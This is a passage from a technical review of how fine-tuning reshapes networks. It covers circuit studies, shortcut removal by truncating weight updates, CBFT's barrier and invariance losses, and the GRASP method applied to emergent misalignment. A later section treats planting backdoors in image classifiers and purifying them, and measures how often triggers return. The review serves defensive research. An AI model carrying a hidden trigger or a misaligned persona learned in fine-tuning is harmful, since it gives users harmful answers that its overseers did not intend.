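The two circuit studies conflict partly because they count different things as change. If a component stays in the circuit but loses nine of its ten connections, Wang and colleagues count nine changed connections and no changed component. Connections would therefore tend to change faster than components even in a fairly stable circuit. Prakash and colleagues' circuit more than doubled in size, but they describe it as the same mechanism because the new heads perform the same functions as the old ones.

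The changed connections seem to matter for learning. When Wang and colleagues gave LoRA extra capacity in the five layers where connections had changed most, the model reached 82.7% on addition and subtraction. It reached 77.5% when they gave the same extra capacity to five random layers.

Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the tasks. A model that already tracks objects fairly well can improve by strengthening its existing circuit, whereas one that cannot do the arithmetic has to build more circuitry. The counting experiment supports this, since what the model learned from fine-tuning depended on how much pre-training had covered the new task. Prakash and colleagues' models were also fine-tuned only on conversations or arithmetic, not on boxes, so there was less pressure to rebuild the object-tracking circuit.

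Model size is a less likely explanation, because Wang and colleagues also studied a model with 6.7 billion weights, about the size of Llama-7B. Their detailed results, however, come from the smaller Pythia. A comparison of Goat and FLoat shows that the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning made almost no difference to the box circuit.

The training objective might explain why Jain and colleagues found a localised change and Lee and colleagues a distributed one. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods such as DPO spread small changes over many weights because they penalise departures from the original model, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. Neither group tested this. The penalty applies to the model's outputs, not directly to its weights. Lee and colleagues also stopped training after only about 6,000 pairs, which may have kept the weights close to their starting values.

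Last-layer retraining showed that a classifier with a shortcut often already encodes the core attribute. It therefore resembles the box-tracking Llama more than the model that could not do arithmetic, and correcting it may need little new computation. But none of these four studies measured the loss at points between the original and fine-tuned weights, so their findings about circuits are not direct evidence about basins.

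### Cutting off the tail of an update

Fine-tuning can also introduce a shortcut that the original model did not have. In that case the shortcut must lie somewhere in the task vector, or weight update, and it might be possible to remove that part and keep the rest. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, try this with the singular value decomposition, which writes the change in each weight matrix, ΔW, as a sum of simple pieces:

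ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u. The singular values σ give the strengths of the pieces, in decreasing order. The method keeps only the strongest pieces of each weight matrix's update and adds them to the base weights, with no further training.

Suppose an update adds (3x₁, x₂) to a layer's output, where x₁ represents the meaning of a comment and x₂ indicates whether the comment mentions a particular group. The update's singular values are 3 and 1. Keeping only the component with the larger singular value leaves (3x₁, 0), which removes the shortcut from the update and preserves the information needed for the task.

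Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned three models, with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion weights, on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where word overlap between a claim and its evidence is a shortcut. They measured the accuracy gap between examples that follow each dataset's shortcut and examples that contradict it. For all 12 combinations of model and dataset, keeping 5–20% of the pieces narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

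According to the abstract, the best result is on CivilComments, where the gap becomes up to five times smaller. But the largest reduction in the detailed results is 68%, for the smallest model, which makes the gap about three times smaller. The smallest reduction is 23%.

Keeping the weakest pieces instead of the strongest destroyed accuracy faster than it narrowed the gap. Keeping random pieces gave intermediate results, so which pieces are kept matters. Models trained with LoRA, which limits the update to a few pieces from the start, never had both full accuracy and a small gap.

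In another control, the team put a marker in front of every negative film review and no positive one. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker so heavily that it scored 51% on a balanced test, compared with 88% for the base model. As they cut the update down to 5% of its pieces, accuracy rose to 87% and the gap almost vanished. Sun and Troitskii say that the marker was the only thing the model could learn, so truncation simply returned it to the base model. (The words of the reviews also predicted the label, but the marker was easier to use.)

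The same thing may explain part of the success on the other datasets. The pieces of a typical update differ only gradually in strength, so it takes about three quarters of them to capture 90% of its total squared strength. Keeping only 5–20% of the pieces therefore shrinks the update considerably and moves the model back towards its parent. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this shrinkage from selective removal of the shortcut. A useful control would be to scale down the whole update evenly, as WiSE-FT does, and compare the gaps at equal accuracy.

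They describe the method as needing no labels, but this is true only of the truncation. They chose the best share of pieces for each model and dataset from its measured gap, and measuring the gap requires knowing which examples contradict the shortcut.

### Blocking one direction during training

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look instead for the unwanted part of the update in its strongest piece. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They treat this as shortcut learning in which the spurious factor is a malicious persona shared by all the training examples. Unlike the shortcut in an image classifier, which is an attribute of the input, the persona is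 a property of the answers the model learns to give.

Their method, GRASP, trains the model twice:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, and find the strongest piece, with directions u and v, of the update to each weight matrix.
2. Discard the update and start again from the original model. At each step, subtract from the gradient g of each weight matrix its component along uvᵀ, which is (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

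If u and v both point along the first coordinate, the subtraction sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. Training then cannot strengthen the link from v to u, but any link in the original model remains. Older methods delete the direction from the model's activations, which also removes any legitimate use of it.

A theorem gives conditions under which the strongest piece matches the spurious factor. Let q be the strength of the average task gradient relative to the spurious one, and r the number of roughly equal directions over which the task is spread. Apart from sampling error, the overlap between the strongest piece and the spurious factor is at least 1 − 2q/√r, where 1 is a perfect match. With q = 0.5 and r = 25, the bound is 0.8. With q = 2 and r = 4, the bound is −1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. GRASP would still block the strongest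 piece then, even if it belonged to the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the piece before removing it.

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Ordinary LoRA | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to other questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | Vulnerable code, the trained task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to other questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
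| Bad medical advice | Adherence to the trained style, out of 5 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Right-leaning score on other topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Financial substance, out of 5 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. For insecure code, the rate with those answers included fell from 59.1% to zero.

To test the choice of the strongest piece, the team also ran the projection with a direction found from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. This worked almost as well after one pass of training on the insecure code, but some misalignment returned after two. None of the comparisons blocks a random direction or the second-strongest piece, which would show how much the choice of direction matters.

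Some of the gains need qualification. The GRASP model in the table had three passes through the insecure code, while the ordinary model had two. After two passes, GRASP reached only 86.2% on the trained task. In the financial experiment, the original model scored 1.69 for substance, so both kinds of fine-tuning made its advice worse, though GRASP worsened it less. GRASP also removed only a little more than half of the political drift, measured from the original model's score of 0.336.

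### Tail or top

The two 2026 methods rest on opposite assumptions about where the unwanted part of an update lies. If the spurious factor were the strongest part, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume, truncation would keep it and discard much of what the update contributes to the task.

Both could be right about their own data. The persona is present in every insecure-code example, while a mention of a group in CivilComments predicts the label only some of the time, so the persona should change the weights more strongly and consistently. The training methods also differ. Sun and Troitskii updated all the weights and found no dominant piece, while in two of the LoRA experiments the strongest piece accounted for about 60% of the update's variance. Neither team tried its method on the other's data. Anyone using either method would need to test directly how much the model relies on the shortcut,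 because the singular values alone do not show which piece carries it.

Both methods also depend on the original model not having the shortcut. Truncation moves a model back towards the original, and GRASP keeps the original's use of the blocked direction, so neither would remove a shortcut learned in pre-training.

Neither paper tests whether a path of low loss connects the models. On CivilComments, the smallest model's accuracy stayed near 81% as truncation narrowed the gap, so there may be a continuous series of good models that rely on the shortcut to different degrees. Confirming that no barrier lies between them would require measuring the loss on the biased training data along the straight line from the full update to the truncated one.

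## Connectivity-based fine-tuning: crossing a barrier on purpose

Lubana and colleagues designed connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) to remove a shortcut that a network had before fine-tuning. CBFT builds on their conjecture that two networks separated by a loss barrier have different mechanisms. If so, pushing a network over a barrier should change its mechanisms, and an additional loss can steer the network towards ignoring the shortcut. *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity* had already proposed "mechanistic fine-tuning" on the same principle.

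CBFT adds two loss terms, each designed to reproduce one feature of the line between a network that relies on a cue and one trained without cues. The first feature is that the loss rises along the line. The second is that the network at the cue-free end has the same loss whether or not an image has a cue.

### The three losses

CBFT needs the old network, with weights θ_C, and two sets of labelled images. One is the original training set, in which the cue predicts the label. The other is a small set known to be free of the cue. The new weights θ start at θ_C, and training lowers the total

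cross-entropy on the cue-free images + L_B + L_I/K,

where K is the number of classes. The first term on its own is ordinary fine-tuning.

L_B is the barrier loss. It mixes the new and old weights in random proportions and measures the loss of the mixed network on the original images:

L_B = average over t of |λ − L((1−t)θ + tθ_C; original images)|.

The new network is at t = 0 and the old one at t = 1. The barrier loss is smallest when the mixed networks in between have a loss close to λ on images that the old network classifies almost perfectly.

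The constant λ is there because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the right class, so it is 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. If the method maximised the loss of the mixed networks, it could keep lowering the total by making those networks more and more confidently wrong, and the other two terms would hardly matter. Minimising the absolute difference between the loss and λ instead pushes the loss up when it is below λ and down when it is above.

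Lubana and colleagues set λ to 1 in every experiment without tuning it, and say the method is fairly robust to its exact value. A cross-entropy of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the right class. A network that guesses evenly has a loss of 2.3 with ten classes and 4.6 with a hundred, so the mixed networks can still do much better than guessing.

The value of t comes from a bell curve centred on 0.5 and cut off at 0 and 1, which is meant to put the barrier in the middle of the line. The loss can't be raised near t = 1 because the old network is fixed, and raising it near t = 0 means making the new network itself worse on images with cues. The curve favours the middle only mildly: its standard deviation is 0.5, so about 56% of the points fall in the middle half of the line, compared with 50% if every point were equally likely. About 22% fall in the quarter nearest the new network,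 where the barrier loss acts almost directly on the new network's answers.

L_I is the invariance loss. For each class, it takes the activations that enter the final layer and averages them twice, over the original images and over the cue-free images. It then adds up the squared distances between the two averages:

L_I = sum over classes k of ‖average activations, original images of class k − average activations, cue-free images of class k‖².

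Because it compares averages, it does not need the same photograph with and without the cue. Someone with a collection of photographs of cows on grass and a few of cows on white backgrounds could compute it.

### Why neither added loss is enough alone

The earlier two-weight model, with output a·s + b·c, shows what each added loss does. The old network relies only on the shortcut c, at (a, b) = (0, 1). Halfway between it and a new network at (a, b), the squared loss on the original data is

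(a + b − 1)²/4.

Training on cue-free data moves a to 1, which makes the halfway loss b²/4. The barrier loss is zero when this equals 1, so b must be 2 or −2. At b = 2 the model relies on the shortcut twice as heavily as before. At b = −2 it answers against the shortcut and misclassifies every original example. (Cross-entropy would rule out b = 2, because it does not penalise a right answer for being too strong.)

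If the output also serves as the activation, the invariance loss divided by the number of classes is b². With a at 1, the two added losses come to

|1 − b²/4| + b²,

which is smallest at b = 0, where the model ignores the shortcut. This model never has a barrier between the old and new networks, so the invariance loss does all the work and the barrier loss stays at 1.

A deep network can satisfy the invariance loss in a way that this model cannot. Suppose that whenever the network detects a box for class k, it produces the average activations of cue-free images of class k, whatever the photograph shows. The two averages then match and the invariance loss is zero, even though the answer depends entirely on the box. Cross-entropy on cue-free images does not penalise this rule because those images have no boxes, and the original images are consistent with it because their boxes always indicate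 the right class. Only the barrier loss discourages the rule, by raising the loss on images where the box gives the right answer.

A network can also satisfy the barrier loss without changing its mechanism. In the earlier two-neuron example, swapping the neurons left the function unchanged and produced a halfway loss of exactly 1. CBFT measures its barrier without first matching neurons, so in principle it could move a network towards a reordered version of itself. Training that starts at the old weights may be unlikely to do this, but the conjecture behind the method concerns only barriers that remain after reordering.

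### Running the training

Lubana and colleagues ran CBFT on the same ResNet-18 networks and 2,500 cue-free images as the simpler methods. They trained for 20 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.01, the medium rate in their comparison, and lowered it on a cosine schedule.

The barrier loss needs one extra step because it depends on the mixed network, while training has to change the new one. If a weight in the new network increases by 1, the same weight in the mixed network increases by only 1 − t. The chain rule therefore gives

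gradient for θ = (1 − t) × gradient for the mixed weights.

The new network receives half of the gradient computed at the mixed weights when t = 0.5 but only a tenth when t = 0.9, so mixtures close to the old network have little influence on training.

Lubana and colleagues compute this gradient explicitly, so they split each round of training into two steps, one for the barrier loss and one for the invariance loss. The split isn't mathematically necessary, since the two gradients could be added instead.

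### Results on the three datasets

The scores below are percentages, averaged over three training runs, for networks whose original training data had a cue share of 60% or 90%.

| Dataset | Cue share | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
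| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |
| Dominoes | 60% | 72.0 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 9.9 |
| Dominoes | 90% | 67.2 | 68.7 | 61.5 | 14.9 |

On CIFAR-10, CBFT nearly eliminates the shortcut. At a cue share of 90%, a random box doesn't change accuracy, and the image-randomised score is 3 points above chance. When the box and the photograph conflict, the network predicts the photograph's class in about 68% of cases and the box's in about 6%. After ordinary fine-tuning at the same initial learning rate, the figures are 45% and 41%. The network still relies slightly on the box, since the correct box raises accuracy from 67.9% to 72.5%.

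The Dominoes results are nearly as good. A random garment lowers accuracy by about 6 points at the 90% share, whereas the network trained from scratch lost 17 points simply because the garment was unfamiliar. However, CBFT is less accurate on plain photographs, scoring 72.0% at a 60% share, compared with 77.4% for ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate.

On CIFAR-100, however, the network relies on the box. At the 90% share, the correct box raises accuracy from 28.5% to 72.9%. When the image is randomised so that only the box indicates the answer, the network scores 46.0%, where chance is 1%. When the box and the photograph conflict, it follows the box about twice as often as the photograph. The image-randomised score, where higher is worse, rises with the cue share from 14.6% to 21.2%, 27.9% and 46.0%. Lubana and colleagues summarise the representations as "completely invariant" to the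 presence of cues, which is wrong for CIFAR-100.

CBFT still improves on ordinary fine-tuning there. At the 90% share, its accuracy with a random box is 23.2%, compared with 9.8% for ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate. But two of the simpler methods, fine-tuning at the small rate (30.9%) and linear probing then fine-tuning (19.6%), have lower image-randomised scores than CBFT, though both are much less accurate with a random box.

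The paper does not explain the weaker results. One possible cause is that 2,500 cue-free images provide only about 25 for each of the hundred classes, compared with 250 in CIFAR-10, so the averages in the invariance loss are less reliable and the network has fewer examples of each object to learn from. The value of λ may also matter, since a loss of 1 is still good for a hundred-class problem.

### What each loss contributes

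Lubana and colleagues removed the two added losses one at a time to separate their effects. The table shows the results at a cue share of 70%. Every version also trains on the cue-free images with cross-entropy, so the version with no added loss is ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate.

| Dataset | Added losses | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
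| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Invariance | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Barrier | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 40.3 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Invariance | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Barrier | 35.7 | 64.2 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
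| Dominoes | None | 76.6 | 96.6 | 42.7 | 58.7 |
| Dominoes | Invariance | 77.4 | 94.2 | 65.8 | 29.2 |
| Dominoes | Barrier | 74.6 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| Dominoes | Both | 71.5 | 70.0 | 59.2 | 12.1 |

Lubana and colleagues say that a network cannot break its reliance on the cue without the barrier loss. This fits the CIFAR-100 results, where the invariance loss alone changes almost nothing. The image-randomised score is 21.2% with the barrier loss and 88.9% without it. Without the barrier loss, the network also scores 99.9% when the cue is kept and 13.7% when it is random, as expected if it had matched the class averages by following the cue.

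On CIFAR-10, the invariance loss accounts for most of the improvement. Alone, it raises accuracy with a random box from 27.7% to 72.1%, and adding the barrier loss raises it only to 72.3%. When the box conflicts with the image, a network given ordinary fine-tuning follows the box about 76% of the time. The invariance loss reduces this to about 11%, and adding the barrier loss reduces it to 2%. On Dominoes, the corresponding rates are about 54%, 22% and 6%.

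The barrier loss alone also works well on CIFAR-10, so either loss removes most of the reliance on the cue there. On Dominoes, the barrier loss alone damages the network, whose accuracy falls from 74.6% on plain photographs to 28.2% when the correct garment is added. Lubana and colleagues explain that a network can create a barrier by becoming anti-correlated with the cue, as the two-weight model does at b = −2, and that the invariance loss prevents this.

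The scores only partly support that explanation. A network that avoided the class indicated by the garment would do badly with the correct garment but well with a random one, which usually indicates a wrong class. This network scores only 24.9% with a random garment. Its image-randomised score of 10.6% is about chance, but avoiding the indicated class should put it well below chance. The networks at cue shares of 80% and 90% have image-randomised scores of 6.9% and 6.3%, so they do seem to avoid the indicated class to some extent. The main problem, however, is that the networks classify photographs poorly whenever any garment is present, which also raises the loss on the original images and so satisfies the barrier loss.

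### How fair is the comparison?

CBFT uses more training data than the methods it is compared with. Ordinary fine-tuning, last-layer retraining, and linear probing followed by fine-tuning use only the 2,500 cue-free images, while CBFT also uses the 47,500 original images and their labels. Someone correcting a downloaded network may not have its original training data, which CBFT requires.

CBFT also needs a set of images known to lack the cue, so people can use it only on shortcuts that someone has already identified. The comparison with the simpler methods is still fair, because they use the same clean images. CBFT doesn't need labels for whether the cue is present or misleading in each original image, so it requires less labeling than methods that sort examples into groups.

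Comparing CBFT with the version that uses only the invariance loss is a fairer test of the barrier, since both train on the same images. Adding the barrier loss raises CIFAR-10 accuracy with a random box by less than 3 points on average across the four cue shares. On Dominoes, it raises accuracy with a random garment at three of the four shares but lowers it at 70%. The main evidence for the barrier loss is therefore the CIFAR-100 results and the lower image-randomised scores on all three datasets.

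Even a large benefit from the barrier loss would not show that crossing a barrier changed the mechanism. The loss uses the original images, so it directly penalises high confidence on images where the cue gives the right answer. The benefit could therefore come from the choice of images as well as from the barrier. A useful control would apply the same penalty only at t = 0, raising the new network's own loss on the original images to 1 without involving the old weights. If this worked as well as CBFT, the benefit would not depend on raising the loss along the line between the networks.

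The ablation scores also don't show whether the networks crossed a barrier, because they only measure accuracy on the four tests. The most interesting networks to check are those trained with the invariance loss alone. If they remain linearly connected to the old network on CIFAR-10, that would show that full fine-tuning can remove most of a shortcut inside the basin. If a barrier appears even though nothing in the training encouraged one, that would support Lubana and colleagues' view.

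CBFT's clearest practical advantage over training on the 2,500 images at a large learning rate is that it avoids most of the loss of accuracy on clean photographs. But the comparison also leaves out an option open to anyone who has the original images, which is to train on both sets together at a large rate.

Finally, every shortcut in these tests is artificial, and the experimenters know exactly which images lack it. A natural background varies from picture to picture and often overlaps with useful information. If the cue-free images also differ from the originals in lighting or pose, the invariance loss will push the network to ignore those differences. Lubana and colleagues leave natural data to future work and suggest making the counterfactual images with generative models.

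### Replications and successors

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of these results, or a test of CBFT on a natural shortcut such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, presents CBFT as a way to keep a system's objectives intact when its data change. It lists "navigation via mode connectivity" as a separate category from methods such as group DRO, which train across several data distributions. The survey has made CBFT better known but adds no experimental evidence for it.

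The clearest reuse of CBFT is in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) study whether the removed influence returns when training resumes. They group CBFT with other methods that push the new weights away from the old ones. In one experiment, they made a ResNet-18 forget a tenth of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10, chosen because they were unusual for their class. They applied CBFT both on its own and as a second stage after another unlearning method.

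That is a different task from removing a shortcut. The forgotten airplanes share no cue that the network should learn to ignore, and success means matching a network retrained without them. The study therefore tests whether CBFT's push away from the old weights is useful, not whether the method makes a network invariant to an attribute. It is also not fully independent of the CBFT paper, because David Krueger is an author of both.

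Research on backdoors has produced methods closely related to the barrier loss. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) follows the path from a backdoored network to its fine-tuned version for four kinds of attack, measuring the loss on clean images and on images with the trigger. It concludes that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the network trapped in a "backdoor region", where the trigger still works. The paper attributes this to the training objective as well as the loss landscape. A repaired network should have a low loss on clean images and a high loss on the attacker's labels for triggered ones, but ordinary fine-tuning optimizes only for the first. CBFT's barrier loss adds a similar second objective by raising the loss on images with cues.

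*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) comes closer to CBFT's procedure. It reports that backdoors can return after a defence has apparently removed them, and attributes this to repaired models not moving far enough from the backdoored model along the path between them. Its method, Path-Aware Minimization, makes extra updates using models interpolated along that path. CBFT similarly computes the gradient of its barrier loss at a mixed network and uses that gradient to update the new network.

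Cheng and Amiri (2026) use the connectivity test to diagnose unlearning methods in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*. They look for paths between unlearned models along which the loss stays low on the data to be kept and high on the data to be forgotten. They infer from the linear paths that most approximate unlearning methods differ mechanistically from retraining. This inference assumes that a barrier indicates a different mechanism, so it is not independent evidence for Lubana and colleagues' conjecture.

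Cheng and Amiri's measurements suggest that a model can reach another basin without a special barrier loss. They compared pairs of models unlearned by the same method and measured how much the scores on the data to be forgotten worsened along the path between them. When the two runs differed only in their random seed, the largest barrier averaged 3.0. It averaged 8.8 when only one run used curriculum learning, which presents the examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when only one used an optimiser that takes account of the curvature of the loss. When both runs used curriculum learning, or both used that optimiser, the largest barriers averaged 2.2 or less.

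They also found large differences in behaviour where there was no obvious barrier. Along one path between two language models, the scores for memorised text and retained knowledge hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100. A method that uses geometry to change a network's behaviour therefore still needs a direct test of that behaviour.

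## Do larger moves in weight space make removal last?

CBFT pushes a network across a barrier on the assumption that this changes how the network makes decisions. If so, a larger move might also be harder to undo. Relearning tests can check this by comparing a treated network with one that never had the behaviour. Researchers have run these tests on planted backdoors and on examples they wanted a model to forget. Work on large learning rates adds evidence about the drawbacks of large moves.

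### Distance and barriers in the two-weight model

The two-weight model shows that removal can last without a barrier. Training on decorrelated data leaves it at (a, b) = (1, 0), where it ignores the shortcut. If training then resumes on the biased data, the loss (a + b − 1)² is already zero, so b stays at 0. In a harder test, c is random and only s predicts the label, so the average loss is a² + (b − 1)². The shortcut then returns, but only as fast as in any other model that starts with b = 0.

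A model can also move a long way without changing its behaviour. If the model had a third weight, multiplying an attribute that is zero in every picture, raising that weight from 0 to 100 would change none of the answers. Similarly, in networks that normalise activations after each layer, halving a layer's weights leaves the normalised output almost the same. Neither distance nor a barrier therefore guarantees that removal will last, though either might still predict it for the moves that training usually makes.

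### Large learning rates and misleading examples

Barsbey and colleagues trained most of their networks from scratch at a constant learning rate until the networks fitted every training example. They then tested the networks on data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Higher learning rates reduced reliance on the shortcut for coloured digits, corrupted photographs and several other artificial datasets. The experiment closest to fine-tuning used a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and showed the same trend on CelebA and Waterbirds.

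Their explanation concerns the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. Suppose a two-class network judges digits by colour, and one picture in 40 has a misleading colour. If the logit for the colour's class exceeds the other by 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31 on an ordinary picture and 1.31 on a misleading one, so the misleading pictures account for about 10% of the total loss. A high learning rate makes the logits grow quickly. Once the gap is 5, the losses are 0.007 and 5.0, and the misleading pictures account for about 95% of the total, so further training mainly reduces the loss on them. In ResNet-18 networks, such examples' peak share of the training loss correlated strongly with accuracy on unbiased test data.

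Barsbey and colleagues compare the resulting updates to a reset of the part of the network that uses the shortcut. Large moves therefore matter in their account, but the exceptions determine the direction of those moves. Cue-free photographs contain no exceptions, so this mechanism cannot explain why a large learning rate removed the cue in Lubana and colleagues' experiments.

### What a network loses by leaving the basin

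Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured the harm from moving too far in weight space. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks on three image tasks. After the first round of fine-tuning, they repeatedly raised the learning rate, lowered it again and saved the network, until they had five saved networks.

With short cycles and low learning rates, accuracy did not drop along the straight line in weight space between the first network and the last. With long cycles and high learning rates, it clearly dropped, so the network had left the basin. Test accuracy fell with each cycle even though training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum. The fall in test accuracy was largest in the runs that left the basin. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that these networks overfitted the new task and lost the benefit of pre-training.

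Being in another basin probably did not cause the loss. The team also fine-tuned networks from separately pre-trained checkpoints, which usually end in different basins, and averaged the predictions of five at a time. With supervised pre-training, these ensembles scored 86.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.7% for ensembles fine-tuned from a single checkpoint. Good solutions therefore exist in other basins, but continued training at a high learning rate did not find them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suspect that this is because such training is guided only by the loss on the new task, not the loss on the pre-training data.

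The study shows a drawback of leaving the basin but doesn't test the supposed benefit, because its networks had no known shortcut. The drawback is consistent with Lubana and colleagues' results with 2,500 clean images, where a large learning rate removed the cue but often left accuracy poor.

### Removing a backdoor along a curve

A backdoor is convenient for testing removal because the experimenters know the trigger and can measure how often it works. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) started with two networks trained on the same poisoned images. In 10% of these images, they had added a trigger and changed the label to the attacker's class. They joined the two networks with a quadratic curve and trained its middle point on a small set of clean images.

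They then used the network at t = 0.1, near one end of the curve. Each of its weights is the sum of 81% of the corresponding weight in the first backdoored network, 18% of that in the trained middle point and 1% of that in the second backdoored network. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Network on the curve | 88% | 1.1% |
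| Fine-tuning | 84% | 1.5% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 88% | 43% |
| Training from scratch | 50% | 0.4% |
| Random noise added to either network | 21% and 24% | 97% and 91% |

The backdoored networks had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%, so the repair did not lower clean accuracy here. With only 50 clean images, clean accuracy fell to 63% for the network on the curve and 46% for the fine-tuned one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both methods gave 89% clean accuracy with 250 images, but the trigger worked 4.3% of the time for the network on the curve and 63% of the time after fine-tuning.

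The loss on clean images stays low along the curve, so a network can stop responding to a trigger without crossing a loss barrier on clean data. The noise results suggest that a move in a random direction can ruin a network without disabling its backdoor, but they are hard to interpret because a damaged network that puts most images in the attacker's class would also seem to respond to the trigger. All these scores describe the networks immediately after repair, so they do not show whether the backdoor would return with further training.

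### Backdoors that return

Min, Qin and colleagues tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They repaired backdoored ResNet-18 networks with five published methods and with their own, path-aware minimisation. Their benchmark was exact purification, which fine-tunes a network on correctly labelled pictures that carry the real trigger. They then briefly retrained every network on mostly clean pictures, with a few that paired the trigger with the attacker's label. The control was a network that had never had a backdoor.

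The scores are averages over four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the original training data poisoned.

| Network | Clean accuracy after repair | Trigger success after repair | Trigger success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP (pruning) | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU (fine-tuning) | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
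| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF (fine-tuning with a reconstructed trigger) | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |

The trigger success rate right after repair barely predicts whether the removal will last. FST had the lowest rate of any repair method, but its backdoor came back almost completely.

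To explain the difference, Min and colleagues tested networks along the straight line between each backdoored network and its repaired version. They found almost no barrier on clean pictures. For triggered pictures, they measured the backdoor error, which is the share of those pictures that the network does not put in the attacker's class. They reported a barrier in this error for every repair method and concluded that all the repaired networks had left the backdoored network's basin.

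The presence of this barrier cannot predict durability, because the networks that relearned the trigger had one too. The barrier is also partly a product of the measure, because a repaired network has a high backdoor error by definition, so the error has to rise somewhere on the line. Min and colleagues also found no barrier between the exactly purified network and the networks repaired in other ways. By their measure, then, networks in the same basin differed greatly in how easily the trigger returned.

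The point at which trigger success rose was more informative. For the methods that failed the test, the trigger worked on more than 20% of pictures by the time the backdoored network supplied slightly more than half of the mixed weights. For exact purification, trigger success stayed low until that share exceeded 80%.

This could reflect distance alone. Suppose the trigger stops working two units away from the backdoored network. It would then work on the first half of the line to a repaired network four units away, but on only the first fifth of the line to one ten units away. The measurements are fractions of each line, so a longer move and a move in a better direction can give the same result.

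Exact purification trained on pictures in which the trigger did not predict the attacker's label, and its loss had no term for distance or barriers. The training data could have produced both the lasting removal and the long stretch where the trigger fails. If so, the geometry did not cause the removal to last.

### Path-aware minimisation

Path-aware minimisation tries to produce that stretch directly. At each step, it takes the current weights θ and moves a distance ρ towards the backdoored weights θ_B. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update θ:

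θ ← θ − η·∇L(θ + ρ·(θ_B − θ)/‖θ_B − θ‖).

The loss L is computed on clean pictures and pictures with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. Once the current network stops responding to the trigger, the triggered pictures contribute little to its gradient. A network slightly closer to θ_B may still respond to the trigger, so its gradient can still drive further weight updates.

Suppose, for example, that a backdoored network has a single weight, θ, which starts at 0, and that its response to the trigger is 1 − θ up to θ = 1 and zero beyond. Ordinary training to reduce the response stops at θ = 1, where the response reaches zero. With ρ = 0.5, the method measures the response at θ − 0.5, so it continues to θ = 1.5. If retraining then moves each network back by 0.3, the response rises to 0.3 in the first and stays at zero in the second.

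CBFT raises the mixed network's loss on images where the cue is right. Path-aware minimisation instead lowers that loss on images where the trigger is misleading, so it trains on data that contradicts the trigger as well as pushing the model away from its old weights.

The strongest evidence for the push comes from varying ρ on one type of trigger. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced trigger success after retraining from 33.3% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy after repair fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. The data stayed the same, so the change in ρ caused the drop in trigger success. It is less clear that distance was the reason, because a larger ρ also trains against networks that respond more strongly to the trigger.

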